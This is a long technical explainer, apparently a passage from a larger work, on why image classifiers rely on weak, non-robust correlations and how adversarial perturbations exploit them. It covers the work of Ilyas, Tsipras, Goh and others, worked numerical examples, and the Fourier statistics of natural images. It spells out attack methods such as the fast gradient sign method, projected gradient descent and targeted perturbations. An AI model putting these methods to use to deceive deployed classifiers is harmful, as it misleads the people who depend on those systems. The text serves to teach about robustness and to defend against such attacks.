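# Weak, non-robust correlations in image data: why classifiers gain accuracy from them and adversaries can exploit them

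## Features, labels and adversarial perturbations

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most are neural networks fitted to large collections of images already labelled with their class. These networks can be very accurate on new images of the same kind. But someone with access to an ordinary network can nearly always make it classify a picture of a cat as "truck" by changing the picture too slightly for a viewer to see. One family of explanations starts with the data. Images of cats and trucks differ in obvious ways, such as ears and wheels, and in many faint statistical ways that nobody notices. A network fitted only for accuracy can use both, and a tiny change to the pixels is enough to reverse the faint differences.

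### How a classifier scores an image

The earlier layers of a typical image network turn the pixels into a list of numbers. For each class, the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products, and the network picks the class with the highest total. Each number is the value of a *feature*, which here means any function that takes an image and returns one number. A feature can measure something a person could name, such as how furry the image looks, but it does not have to. The brightness of one pixel minus that of its neighbour is also a feature.

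For two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write the classifier as

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

where x is the image, the sum runs over the features f, w_f is the weight on each, and b is a constant.

*Standard training* picks the features and weights that minimise the average loss on unaltered images, where the loss is a number that is high when the prediction is bad. The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is −E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))], where E is the average over images and their labels. A feature affects this loss only through its average agreement with the label, so it doesn't matter whether a person can see the feature or how easily someone could tamper with it. As Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, any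 feature with even a slight correlation with the label is therefore useful to a standard classifier.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first shift and scale every feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Without this step, anyone could make a feature look more useful by multiplying it by ten. When the two classes are equally common, E[y·f(x)] is then the ordinary correlation between feature and label. If it comes out negative, −f is the useful feature. The definitions are:

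- A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.
- It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ. Here δ is a change to the pixels, and "allowed" means within some fixed limit.
- It is *useful but non-robust* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the robust condition for every γ ≥ 0.

The minimum is taken for each image before averaging, so the adversary sees the image and its label and chooses the worst change for that image.

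In an invented example, each image is a patch of 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The pixel positions are divided into 50 light and 50 dark squares, as on a chessboard. Let r be the average brightness on the light squares minus the average on the dark squares, which measures a very fine texture. Suppose r averages +0.01 in class +1 and −0.01 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 over all patches. The scaled feature is f = r/0.05, and E[y·f(x)] = 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so f is 0.2-useful. By itself, f is a poor classifier. If r is normally distributed within each class, the sign of f gives the right label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

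Suppose an adversary can change every pixel by at most 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. For a patch of class +1, the worst change darkens the light squares and brightens the dark ones, each by 0.02. That lowers r by 0.04 and f by 0.8. For class −1, the adversary does the opposite. The average of y·f(x+δ) is therefore 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so f, though useful, is non-robust. Its sign now gives the right label only about 27% of the time, and a classifier that relied on it would do worse than chance.

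With a limit of 0.002 per pixel, the same feature f loses only 0.08, which leaves 0.12, so it counts as robust. Robustness depends on both the feature and the limit.

Average brightness can remain correlated with the label under attack. Suppose its mean is 0.1 above the overall mean in one class and 0.1 below it in the other, and its overall standard deviation is 0.2. Its correlation with the label is then 0.5. An adversary who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can shift the average by 0.02, or 0.1 standard deviations, which reduces the correlation to 0.4.

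Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the general rule for any feature that is a weighted sum of pixels:

robust usefulness = E[y·f(x)] − ε · (size of the weights) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum)

Here ε is the limit, and for a per-pixel limit the "size" is the sum of the absolute weights. The chessboard's weights are ±1/50 and their absolute values sum to 2, so the formula gives 0.02 × 2/0.05 = 0.8, as found above. The chessboard is fragile because the standard deviation in the denominator is small. Images naturally vary little along that pattern, so a small artificial change is large by comparison.

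The definition has a known flaw, which Goh also points out. Suppose the chessboard carried no information about the class and was uncorrelated with average brightness. An equal mixture of the two, rescaled to variance 1, would have a correlation of 0.35 with the label. The worst change at 0.02 per pixel would lower this by 0.57. The mixture would therefore meet the definition of a useful non-robust feature, although all its information about the class comes from brightness, which is robust. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concede the point about the definition but reply that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation of their results.

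### Three image collections

Most of the experiments on this subject use small, old datasets, because the methods are expensive to run.

MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits*, holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of single digits, each 28 by 28 pixels and greyscale. CIFAR-10, from *The CIFAR-10 dataset* by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, holds 50,000 training and 10,000 test colour images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It groups some of the original classes into nine broad ones: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

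### Adversarial examples and budgets

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier err, and the changed image is an *adversarial example*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the second term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took a correctly classified image and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. An exact search is hard, so they used an approximate one, which worked for every image they tried on every network. They could make AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, return "ostrich" for pictures of other things.

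Random noise does far less harm than tailored perturbations. On MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused one of Szegedy and colleagues' small networks no errors on its training images. Perturbations tailored to that network averaged only 0.058 on the same scale, yet they made it misclassify every image. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one model can fool another, which is called *transfer*. Images altered to fool a slightly larger network made this small one err 20.3% of the time. The basic definition of an adversarial example has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also describes a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, carefully made change.

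The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the maximum allowed size of a perturbation, usually measured in one of two ways. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter the whole image but no part of it by much. An ℓ2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them.

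The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are easy to compare on CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Ilyas and colleagues use an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, this budget changes each value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps, which permits an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. Results at different budgets are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same images.

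Both measures only roughly approximate which changes people fail to notice. Rotating an image by a few degrees can produce a large change by both measures without altering what the image shows. Conversely, Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, leaving nothing to classify.

### How an attack finds a perturbation

Training a network involves computing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The same calculation, run with respect to the pixels, tells an attacker which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

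x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y) )

L is the loss, θ stands for the model's weights, and ∇ₓ L is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope.

When the score is a weighted sum of pixels, this step is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation, and it changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A change of that size is visible on MNIST, but people still read the digits easily because nearly all the pixels are either ink or blank. The perturbation looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

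In a deep network the slopes change as the image changes, so one large step may miss the worst point. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps, recomputes the slopes after each, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find a much worse perturbation, although an isolated one that gradients never lead to could still exist.

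Attackers can also aim at a particular wrong class t by changing the image in steps that lower the loss for t. If t is "truck", for example, a cat image comes to score highly as a truck while still looking like a cat. Ilyas and colleagues use this targeted form of attack to build their altered training sets.

### Adversarial training

The usual defence puts the attack inside the training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

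min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x+δ, y) ]

The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization fits the weights as in ordinary training. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD on every image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images under their original labels. The attack has to run again after each update because changing the weights changes which perturbation is worst.

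In the invented example above, the chessboard texture has a correlation of 0.2 under standard training, so giving it positive weight lowers the loss. Against an adversary that can change each pixel by up to 0.02, the correlation falls to −0.6, and the same weight raises the loss. Average brightness still has a positive correlation of 0.4 against this adversary, so the classifier keeps using it.

Adversarial training fails when the attack used during training is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against the one-step attack with large perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of perturbations that attack produces but showed no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered. Some small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though the same networks became accurate classifiers under standard training.

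Researchers report two scores for such models. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images the model classifies correctly, and *robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 98.8% standard accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy against their strongest attack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% and 45.8%, at a budget of 8 pixel-value steps. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

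### Three views of what perturbations exploit

Ilyas and colleagues hold that perturbations reverse real evidence about the class. They found that images perturbed towards a wrong class and relabelled with it can train a classifier that works on ordinary images. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, argues that some perturbations exploit only faults of the trained model. A third view is that the patterns that perturbations exploit are either shortcuts, which predict the label under one dataset or training method but fail when these change, or fragments of visible features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) supports the second possibility, arguing that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. The three views differ on whether the signal lies in the data or in the trained model, and on whether a classifier that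 stops using it must lose accuracy.

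## How many weak correlations make an accurate but fragile classifier

The chessboard texture in the invented example gives the right label only about 58% of the time. A classifier that adds up thousands of such weak hints can be right almost always, but an adversary can make nearly all its predictions wrong by slightly shifting every hint at once. Tsipras and colleagues built a model of data in which both effects can be derived with simple arithmetic.

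### Pooling weak features

In the model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example consists of d + 1 numbers:

- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- x₂ to x_{d+1} come independently from N(ηy, 1), the normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small positive number.

So x₁ is a strong feature, and each of the other d features is only weakly correlated with the right label. The exact settings matter little. The first version of the paper fixes p at 0.7, while *Kernels, Data & Physics*, a set of summer-school lecture notes by Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues (2023), uses p = 0.9 and η = 10/√d. This section uses p = 0.95, d = 3,072 (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image) and η = 3/√d ≈ 0.054.

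Write Φ(t) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The sign of one weak feature matches the label with probability Φ(0.054), or about 52.2%. The average of all d weak features still has mean ηy, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d, because independent errors mostly cancel. Its sign is therefore right with probability

Φ(η√d) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.87%

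which beats the 95% of the strong feature.

Now let an adversary move every weak feature by 2η ≈ 0.108 against the label. For any one feature this is a small change, about a ninth of its standard deviation. But the shifts all point the same way, so they don't cancel, and the mean of the average goes from ηy to −ηy. The average is now right with probability Φ(−3), or 0.13%. With η held at 0.054, the damage grows with the number of features in the average:

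| Weak features averaged | Right on unaltered examples | Right after a shift of 0.108 per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 4.3% |
| 3,072 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

Random changes of the same size barely affect accuracy. If each feature moves up or down by 0.108 with equal probability, the changes cancel just as the original noise does, and the average is still right 99.86% of the time. Szegedy and colleagues' networks showed the same contrast between random noise and tailored perturbations.

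If pixel values had a standard deviation of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.108 standard deviations would be about seven of the 255 brightness steps, close to the perturbation budget of eight that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The average reaches 99.87% accuracy when η = 3/√d, so the more features there are, the weaker each can be and the smaller the shift that reverses it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, a shift of about 0.015 standard deviations would be enough.

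In this model, adversarial examples also transfer between classifiers for a simple reason. Any classifier that standard training fits to a sample from this distribution will rely on the same weak features. Tsipras and colleagues point out that a perturbation that shifts each of these features towards −y will therefore fool classifiers trained on separate samples.

### Why high accuracy caps robust accuracy

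A cleverer classifier than the plain average might seem able to keep the 99.87% and resist the attack. Theorem 2.1 of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out for every classifier, including any neural network. If its standard accuracy on this distribution is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε ≥ 2η is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

Here δ is an error rate, not a perturbation, and p is at least ½.

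The proof uses an attack that moves every weak feature by 2η against the label and leaves x₁ alone. After the attack, the weak features of a class +1 example have the same distribution as those of an unattacked class −1 example, and vice versa. So the same kinds of input occur with and without the attack, and only their frequencies and correct labels change.

The inputs fall into two groups, depending on whether x₁ has the same sign as the centre of the weak features. In unaltered examples, that centre is on the side of the true label, so the signs agree whenever x₁ is right. The attack moves the centre to the wrong side, so the signs then agree only when x₁ is wrong.

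| | Share of unaltered examples | Share of attacked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Signs agree | p | 1 − p |
| Signs disagree | 1 − p | p |

Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples where the signs agree, and b its error rate where they disagree. Then:

1. The standard error is p·a + (1 − p)·b, which by assumption is at most δ.
2. An attacked example looks exactly like an unaltered one with the opposite label. Whatever answer is wrong for the unaltered example is right for the attacked one. The accuracy under this attack is therefore (1 − p)·a + p·b.
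3. Multiply the standard error by p/(1 − p). The b term becomes p·b, the same as in step 2. The a term becomes p²/(1 − p) · a, which is at least (1 − p)·a because p ≥ ½.
4. So the accuracy under this attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, and hence at most δ·p/(1 − p). The worst attack within the budget does at least as much harm, so robust accuracy obeys the same cap.

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one that matches the average's 99.87% standard accuracy can have at most about 2.6%. At 95% standard accuracy, the cap on robust accuracy is also 95%. A classifier that uses only x₁ reaches this cap if ε is below 1, because the adversary then can't flip the sign of x₁.

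More training data would not raise the cap, because the proof is about the distribution itself, not a sample from it. A better strong feature would raise it. With p = 0.99, a classifier can have 99% standard and 99% robust accuracy at once. The theorem implies a trade-off only where the weak features together carry information that the robust feature lacks. It does not show whether photographs meet this condition or how much accuracy robust networks lose on CIFAR-10.

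### What each kind of training selects

The cap applies to every classifier but doesn't determine which one training will find. Tsipras and colleagues determine this for linear classifiers in Theorem 2.2. They use the loss of a support vector machine, max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx), where w is the list of weights and wᵀx is the weighted sum of the features. The loss is zero only if the weighted sum has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The weight vector has length 1, so giving one feature more weight leaves less for the others. In the proof, η is 4/√d.

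The weak features are interchangeable, so they all get the same weight and can be summarized by z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and standard deviation 1. A classifier with all its weight on z has an average loss below 0.0004. If its weight on z is instead less than 1/√2, or about 0.71, its weight on x₁ is more than 0.71, because the weight vector has length 1. In the examples where x₁ is wrong, z is then often too small to outweigh it, and the average loss is above 0.016. The overall loss is therefore above 0.016 × (1 − p), which for p up to 0.975 is worse than ignoring x₁.

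Standard training therefore puts at least as much weight on z as on x₁, and z determines nearly every prediction. The resulting classifier has more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy at ε = 2η.

Under adversarial training, the worst perturbation adds ε times the sum of the absolute weights to the quantity inside the loss. A weak feature with positive weight w_i lowers this quantity by w_i·η on average, but the attack raises it by w_i·ε. The net effect is w_i·(ε − η), which is positive when ε exceeds η. (The printed proof has the wrong sign at this step, but the conclusion holds.) Removing the feature then lowers the loss, so adversarial training sets every weak weight to zero and keeps only x₁. Standard and robust accuracy are then both p.

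*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) later replaces this all-or-nothing choice with a gradual one. It derives the best linear classifier against an ℓ∞ adversary for two Gaussian classes whose features have independent noise of equal size. Each feature's weight is proportional to its mean after the mean is moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. With ε = 0.1, features with means of 0.3, 0.15 and 0.054 get weights proportional to 0.2, 0.05 and 0. A robust classifier therefore ignores features below the threshold and also gives those just above it less weight than a standard classifier would.

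Under this rule, the same classifier would be best with and without an adversary if all the non-zero means were equally large and larger than ε, because the subtraction would leave the proportions between the weights unchanged. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the exact condition for Gaussian classes in general. When the features are uncorrelated, the condition requires a symmetry among the means that the paper calls "unimaginable to hold in practice".

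### What happens when the weak features share noise

The arithmetic so far assumes that the weak features' errors are independent. In photographs they aren't, because neighbouring pixels are usually about equally bright.

Suppose that the noise in any two weak features has a correlation of c. The variance of their average is then

(1 + (d − 1)·c) / d

instead of 1/d. With c = 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a plot of two features, the variance is almost 32 times as large. The average of 3,072 features is now right only about 70% of the time, which is what 97 independent features would achieve. Adding more features of the same strength hardly helps, because the shared noise never averages out. Even infinitely many would stop at 70.6%. A classifier fitted for accuracy would then rely mainly on the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and would be much harder to attack.

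This seriously limits the model and makes raw pixels poor candidates for the weak features. But the limit depends on the pattern of the class difference as well as on the noise. Suppose that half of the weak features have mean +ηy and the other half −ηy, and that the noise in any two features still has a correlation of 0.01. The natural classifier subtracts the second half from the first, which removes the noise they share, and accuracy returns to 99.87%. An adversary can still reverse the class difference in every weak feature by shifting each one by 2η.

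The chessboard texture is a subtraction of this kind. Neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together, so the difference between the light and dark squares varies little from image to image. Even a tiny difference between classes can therefore be detectable.

### Why accurate classifiers favour low-variance directions

For Gaussian classes there is an exact rule that covers all these cases. Let the two classes be N(μ, Σ) and N(−μ, Σ). Here μ is the mean of class +1, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. The most accurate classifier picks the class under which the image is more probable. The logarithms of the two probability densities differ by 2xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so, as Ilyas and colleagues write it, the prediction is

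sign( xᵀΣ⁻¹μ )

If the features are uncorrelated, the weight on each is its mean divided by its variance. A feature with a tiny mean can still get a large weight if its variance is even smaller. The same rule applies to correlated features after a change of axes, which describes each image through patterns that vary independently of one another. Each such pattern is a *direction* in the space of images.

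In an invented example, two classes of images differ along two directions. Along a coarse direction, such as overall brightness, the class means are +10 and −10 and the standard deviation is 10. Along a fine direction, the means are +0.2 and −0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by the size of its class mean divided by its variance, which gives 10/100 = 0.1 for the coarse direction and 0.2/0.01 = 20 for the fine one. The fine direction gets 200 times the weight, although the class difference along it is 50 times smaller.

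| Directions used | Unaltered | After the worst shift of length 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse only | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| Fine only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both | 98.7% | 9.0% |

For the classifier that uses both directions, the worst shift is almost entirely along the fine direction. It moves the fine mean from 0.2 to −0.2 and lowers the average score from 5 to −3. The coarse direction still raises the score for the correct class, but it has too little weight to offset this drop. A shift of 0.4 along the coarse direction is only 4% of that direction's standard deviation.

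The numbers are invented, but natural images have a similar imbalance. Their variance falls roughly as a power law from coarse patterns to fine ones.

### Two measures of distance

Ilyas and colleagues describe this kind of vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring how far an image has moved. The adversary's budget limits the ℓ2 distance, under which a shift of 0.4 is the same size in every direction. The classifier in effect divides a shift by the standard deviation of the data in that direction, which gives the *Mahalanobis distance*. A shift of 0.4 is then 4 standard deviations along the fine direction and 0.04 along the coarse one. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a shift with a small ℓ2 distance has a large Mahalanobis distance.

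They make this precise for an adversary who pays a penalty for longer perturbations, at a rate C. For a model that has learned the true mean and covariance, the attack raises the average loss by

Σᵢ (1 + 1/(C·vᵢ − 1))² − d

where the vᵢ are the variances of the data along its d independent directions and C is large enough for every C·vᵢ to exceed 1. If the total variance is fixed, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, in which case the two measures of distance agree up to a constant. With C = 2 and two directions of variance 1, the increase is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6 it is about 36, and nearly all of that comes from the direction with the smaller variance.

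The formula doesn't fully explain misclassification, because it doesn't include μ. The loss measures how improbable an image is under the fitted distribution, and an attack can raise it without changing the predicted label. A low-variance direction adds the same amount to the sum whether or not the classes differ along it, but it can be a useful non-robust feature only if they do, as in the coarse-and-fine example.

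Ilyas and colleagues then work out what training against an ℓ2 adversary does to the learned distribution. For small enough budgets, and in a slightly simplified version of the problem, the learned mean is still the true one, but the learned variance in a direction with true variance v becomes

v/2 + 1/λ + √( v/λ + v²/4 )

The quantity 1/λ is zero without an adversary and grows with the adversary's budget. With an adversary, the model overestimates the variance in every direction, by the largest factor where the true variance is smallest.

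In the invented two-direction example, with 1/λ set to 1 for illustration, the formula raises the coarse variance from 100 to about 102 and the fine variance from 0.01 to about 1.1. The weight on the fine direction drops from 200 times the coarse weight to less than twice it. Standard accuracy falls from 98.7% to 85.0%, losing almost all of the gain from the fine direction, while accuracy after the worst shift of 0.4 rises from 9.0% to 83.0%.

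The same example explains why adversarial perturbations look odd. An ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier moves the image along the weight vector, which here is about 89 degrees from the line joining the two class means, so the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the visible difference between the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues' perturbation similarly looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7. With the robustly learned variances, the angle shrinks to about 60 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove more generally that, for the worst choice of class means, robust training brings the two directions closer together.

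### Handwritten fives and sevens

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether real data behave like the model by training linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, with each of the 784 pixels as a feature. The classifier given standard training had 92.10% accuracy on unmodified test images and 14.95% under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2.

The test figures for adversarial training contain an error. The table lists 70.05% accuracy on unaltered images and 74.65% under attack, but an attack can't raise accuracy, because the adversary can always leave an image unchanged. The first version of the paper, *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness*, has the 70.05% and the standard classifier's 92.10% the other way round. That would remove the contradiction, but the standard classifier's accuracy would then fall from 98% on its training images to 70% on test images, which would be strange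 for a linear model with 784 weights and some 12,000 training images. So the 92.10% is also in some doubt.

Accuracy on the training images is the safer guide, because those figures are the same in both versions and consistent with one another:

| | Unaltered training images | Under attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 98.38% | 13.69% |
| Adversarial training | 94.05% | 76.05% |

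Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about four points here but raises accuracy under attack by 62 points. These figures were measured on the images used to train both classifiers, so they may overstate the accuracy of each.

The weights follow the pattern the theory predicts. Tsipras and colleagues compared each pixel's weight with its correlation with the label. Standard training gave weight even to pixels with very weak correlations. Adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold, roughly the point where the pixel's average agreement with the label, |E[y·xᵢ]|, drops below ε.

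They also tried to get robustness without adversarial training, by ranking the pixels by correlation and running standard training on only the top ones. As they added more weakly correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. With only a few strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the one from adversarial training. This is good evidence that the weakly correlated pixels cause the fragility in this task. It's less clear how far the result extends, because a single pixel can be a strong feature in MNIST but rarely is in a photograph.

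Some of the weight on weak pixels may come from correlations that exist only in the training set. In a finite training set, a pixel unrelated to the label will still correlate with it slightly by chance, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 500 heads. With 12,000 images, a chance correlation is typically about 0.01. Standard training has no way to distinguish it from a genuine correlation of the same size, so the classifier uses both.

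Chance errors of this kind can make a classifier fragile even where a robust one exists. Cagnetta and colleagues describe a result by Schmidt and colleagues for two Gaussian classes with d features, in which the class difference per feature is about 1 and the noise in each feature may be as large as a constant times d^¼. A single labelled image is enough to learn an accurate classifier, whose weights are the image multiplied by its label. Each weight is then mostly error, but the errors are unrelated to the noise in a new image, so their effects largely cancel. An ℓ∞ adversary can shift every pixel in line with the error in its weight, so that the effects add up instead. To limit the resulting loss of accuracy, the number of training images has to grow in proportion to √d, which is about 55 for an image the size of CIFAR-10's.

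In the Gaussian case, more data would remove the part of the fragility that comes from errors in the trained classifier's weights. No amount of data removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, where the weak correlations are real.

### Two ways to build a useful non-robust feature

In the pooling model, a single weak feature is of little use because, when scaled to variance 1, it has a correlation of only 0.054 with the label. The average of all 3,072 weak features, scaled the same way, has a correlation of 0.95, which the shift of 0.108 changes to −0.95. The average is the useful non-robust feature, and checking the weak features one at a time would not reveal it.

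Goh tested candidate features for telling trucks from frogs in real images from CIFAR-10. The candidates were the singular vectors of the data, a set of mutually perpendicular patterns that can be combined to describe any image. He plotted how useful each pattern was against how robust it was to an ℓ2 adversary. The high-frequency patterns, which contain fine detail, were both less useful and less robust than the coarse ones. No pattern stood out as useful but non-robust.

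Goh therefore built a feature by discarding every pattern above a chosen level of robustness, giving each remaining pattern a plus or minus sign according to its correlation with the label, and adding them up. The rescaled sum was both useful and non-robust. It corresponds to the average in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, but is built from real images. Goh considers it the closest of his constructions to what Ilyas and colleagues have in mind.

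Another way to find candidates is to study very wide neural networks mathematically. In the limit of infinite width, a network's prediction becomes a fixed formula that compares the new image with each training image, and this formula splits into a sum of separate features. Cagnetta and colleagues report that for several common network designs, these features fall into robust and non-robust groups. On cars and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, some of the non-robust features are very accurate but look like random patterns to a viewer. Whether ordinary networks have the same features is still an open question.

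Goh's other construction blends a robust, useful pattern with a non-robust, useless one:

(1 − α) · (non-robust pattern) + α · (robust pattern)

The mixture of average brightness and an uninformative chessboard was an example of this. For suitable values of α between 0 and 1, it meets the definition, just as the sum of weak patterns does.

Removing the fragile patterns from the images has opposite effects on the two constructions. A classifier based on the sum of weak patterns falls to chance, because none of its patterns remain. The blend improves, because it loses only noise. The definition can't distinguish them because it depends only on each function's correlation with the label before and after an attack, and not on which part of the function supplies that correlation.

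There is also no unique way to divide a classifier into features. If a linear score adds brightness to an uninformative chessboard pattern, the same classifier can count as having one useful, non-robust feature or two features, one robust and one useless. The definition alone is therefore not enough to establish that a network "uses non-robust features", and Goh leaves a better definition as an open problem.

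An experiment can distinguish the two cases even though the definition can't. Suppose someone perturbs each image towards a wrong class, chosen according to its original class, and relabels it to match. If the attacked classifier relied on blends, the perturbation would change only their useless part, and the robust part would still show the original class. A new classifier trained on these images would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label, so it would fail on ordinary images. If the perturbation instead reverses many weak but genuine correlations, the new classifier can learn those and do better than chance on ordinary images.

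## Where weak class differences occur in natural images

The chessboard texture and the fine direction were invented examples. Researchers usually look for real patterns of this kind by splitting photographs into coarse and fine detail, removing one or the other, and measuring how a classifier's accuracy changes.

### Images as sums of waves

The *Fourier transform* rewrites an image as a sum of regular light-and-dark waves, each with its own direction and spacing. For a greyscale image X that is H pixels high and W pixels wide, Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, define it as

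F(k, l) = (1/√(HW)) · Σ X(h, w) · e^(−2πi(kw/W + lh/H))

The sum runs over all pixels. Here h and w are a pixel's row and column, and k and l are the numbers of cycles the wave completes across and down the image. F(k, l) is a complex number whose size is the strength of the wave, or *amplitude*, and whose angle, the *phase*, determines where the light bands fall.

Low frequencies, or waves with few cycles, make up broad areas of light and shade. High frequencies make up sharp edges and fine texture, and a chessboard pattern of single pixels has the highest frequency the grid can hold. The transform loses no information, so deleting some waves and running it backwards gives a filtered image. A *low-pass* filter keeps the low frequencies, and a *high-pass* filter keeps the high ones.

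The square of a wave's amplitude is its power. In natural images, power falls with frequency roughly as

P(ω) ∝ A / |ω|^(2−η)

where |ω| is the frequency, and A and η vary with the type of image, η usually being small. If η is zero, a wave with 16 cycles has 1/256 of the power of a wave with one cycle. The light bands of a given wave fall in different places in different photographs, so its average over many images is close to zero and its power is roughly its variance. The standard deviation at 16 cycles is therefore about a sixteenth of the standard deviation at one cycle.

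The transform defined above preserves ℓ2 length, so a shift of a given length is sixteen times as large relative to the images' natural variation at 16 cycles as it is at one cycle. Fine detail therefore has low variance, and accurate classifiers weight it heavily if the classes differ in it, though the power law alone doesn't establish that they do.

### Predicting a scene from its spectrum

Some class differences are visible in the amplitudes alone. In 2001 Oliva and Torralba published a model that sorts photographs into eight scene categories. *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization* (Loschky and Larson, 2008) reports that the model was right 86% of the time using only the amplitudes for the whole picture, with no information about where each pattern occurred. Random guessing would give 12.5%. Adding the locations raised accuracy only to 92%. According to Jo and Bengio,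 *Statistics of natural image categories* (Torralba and Oliva, 2003) also used image statistics to predict whether a scene contained particular objects.

People may use the same information to a small extent. Loschky and Larson describe an experiment by Guyader and colleagues in which viewers saw one image just before categorizing another. A preview with the right amplitudes and random phases sped them up as much as an ordinary photograph of the scene did, but both saved only 15 to 18 milliseconds.

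A classifier can therefore predict a label quite well without locating or recognising any object. These results don't show that the amplitudes are fragile, since many of them describe coarse structure. How easily an adversary could alter them depends on the frequency. Suppose the pixels of a 32 by 32 greyscale image have a standard deviation of 0.25. If power follows an exact inverse-square law, waves with more than 11 cycles across the image contain about 15% of the variance. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could raise the power in this band by about 35% by amplifying the detail already there. The same budget would raise the total power of the coarser waves by only about 14%. If two classes differed by a third in their power in the fine band, this change could erase the difference.

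### Removing waves that people hardly miss

Jo and Bengio tested whether networks recognise objects or rely on surface statistics, which are low-level regularities that don't describe the object itself. Ordinary test accuracy can't distinguish the two, because training and test images come from the same source and share the same regularities. Jo and Bengio therefore made filtered copies of CIFAR-10 that changed the images' frequency spectrum but kept the objects recognisable.

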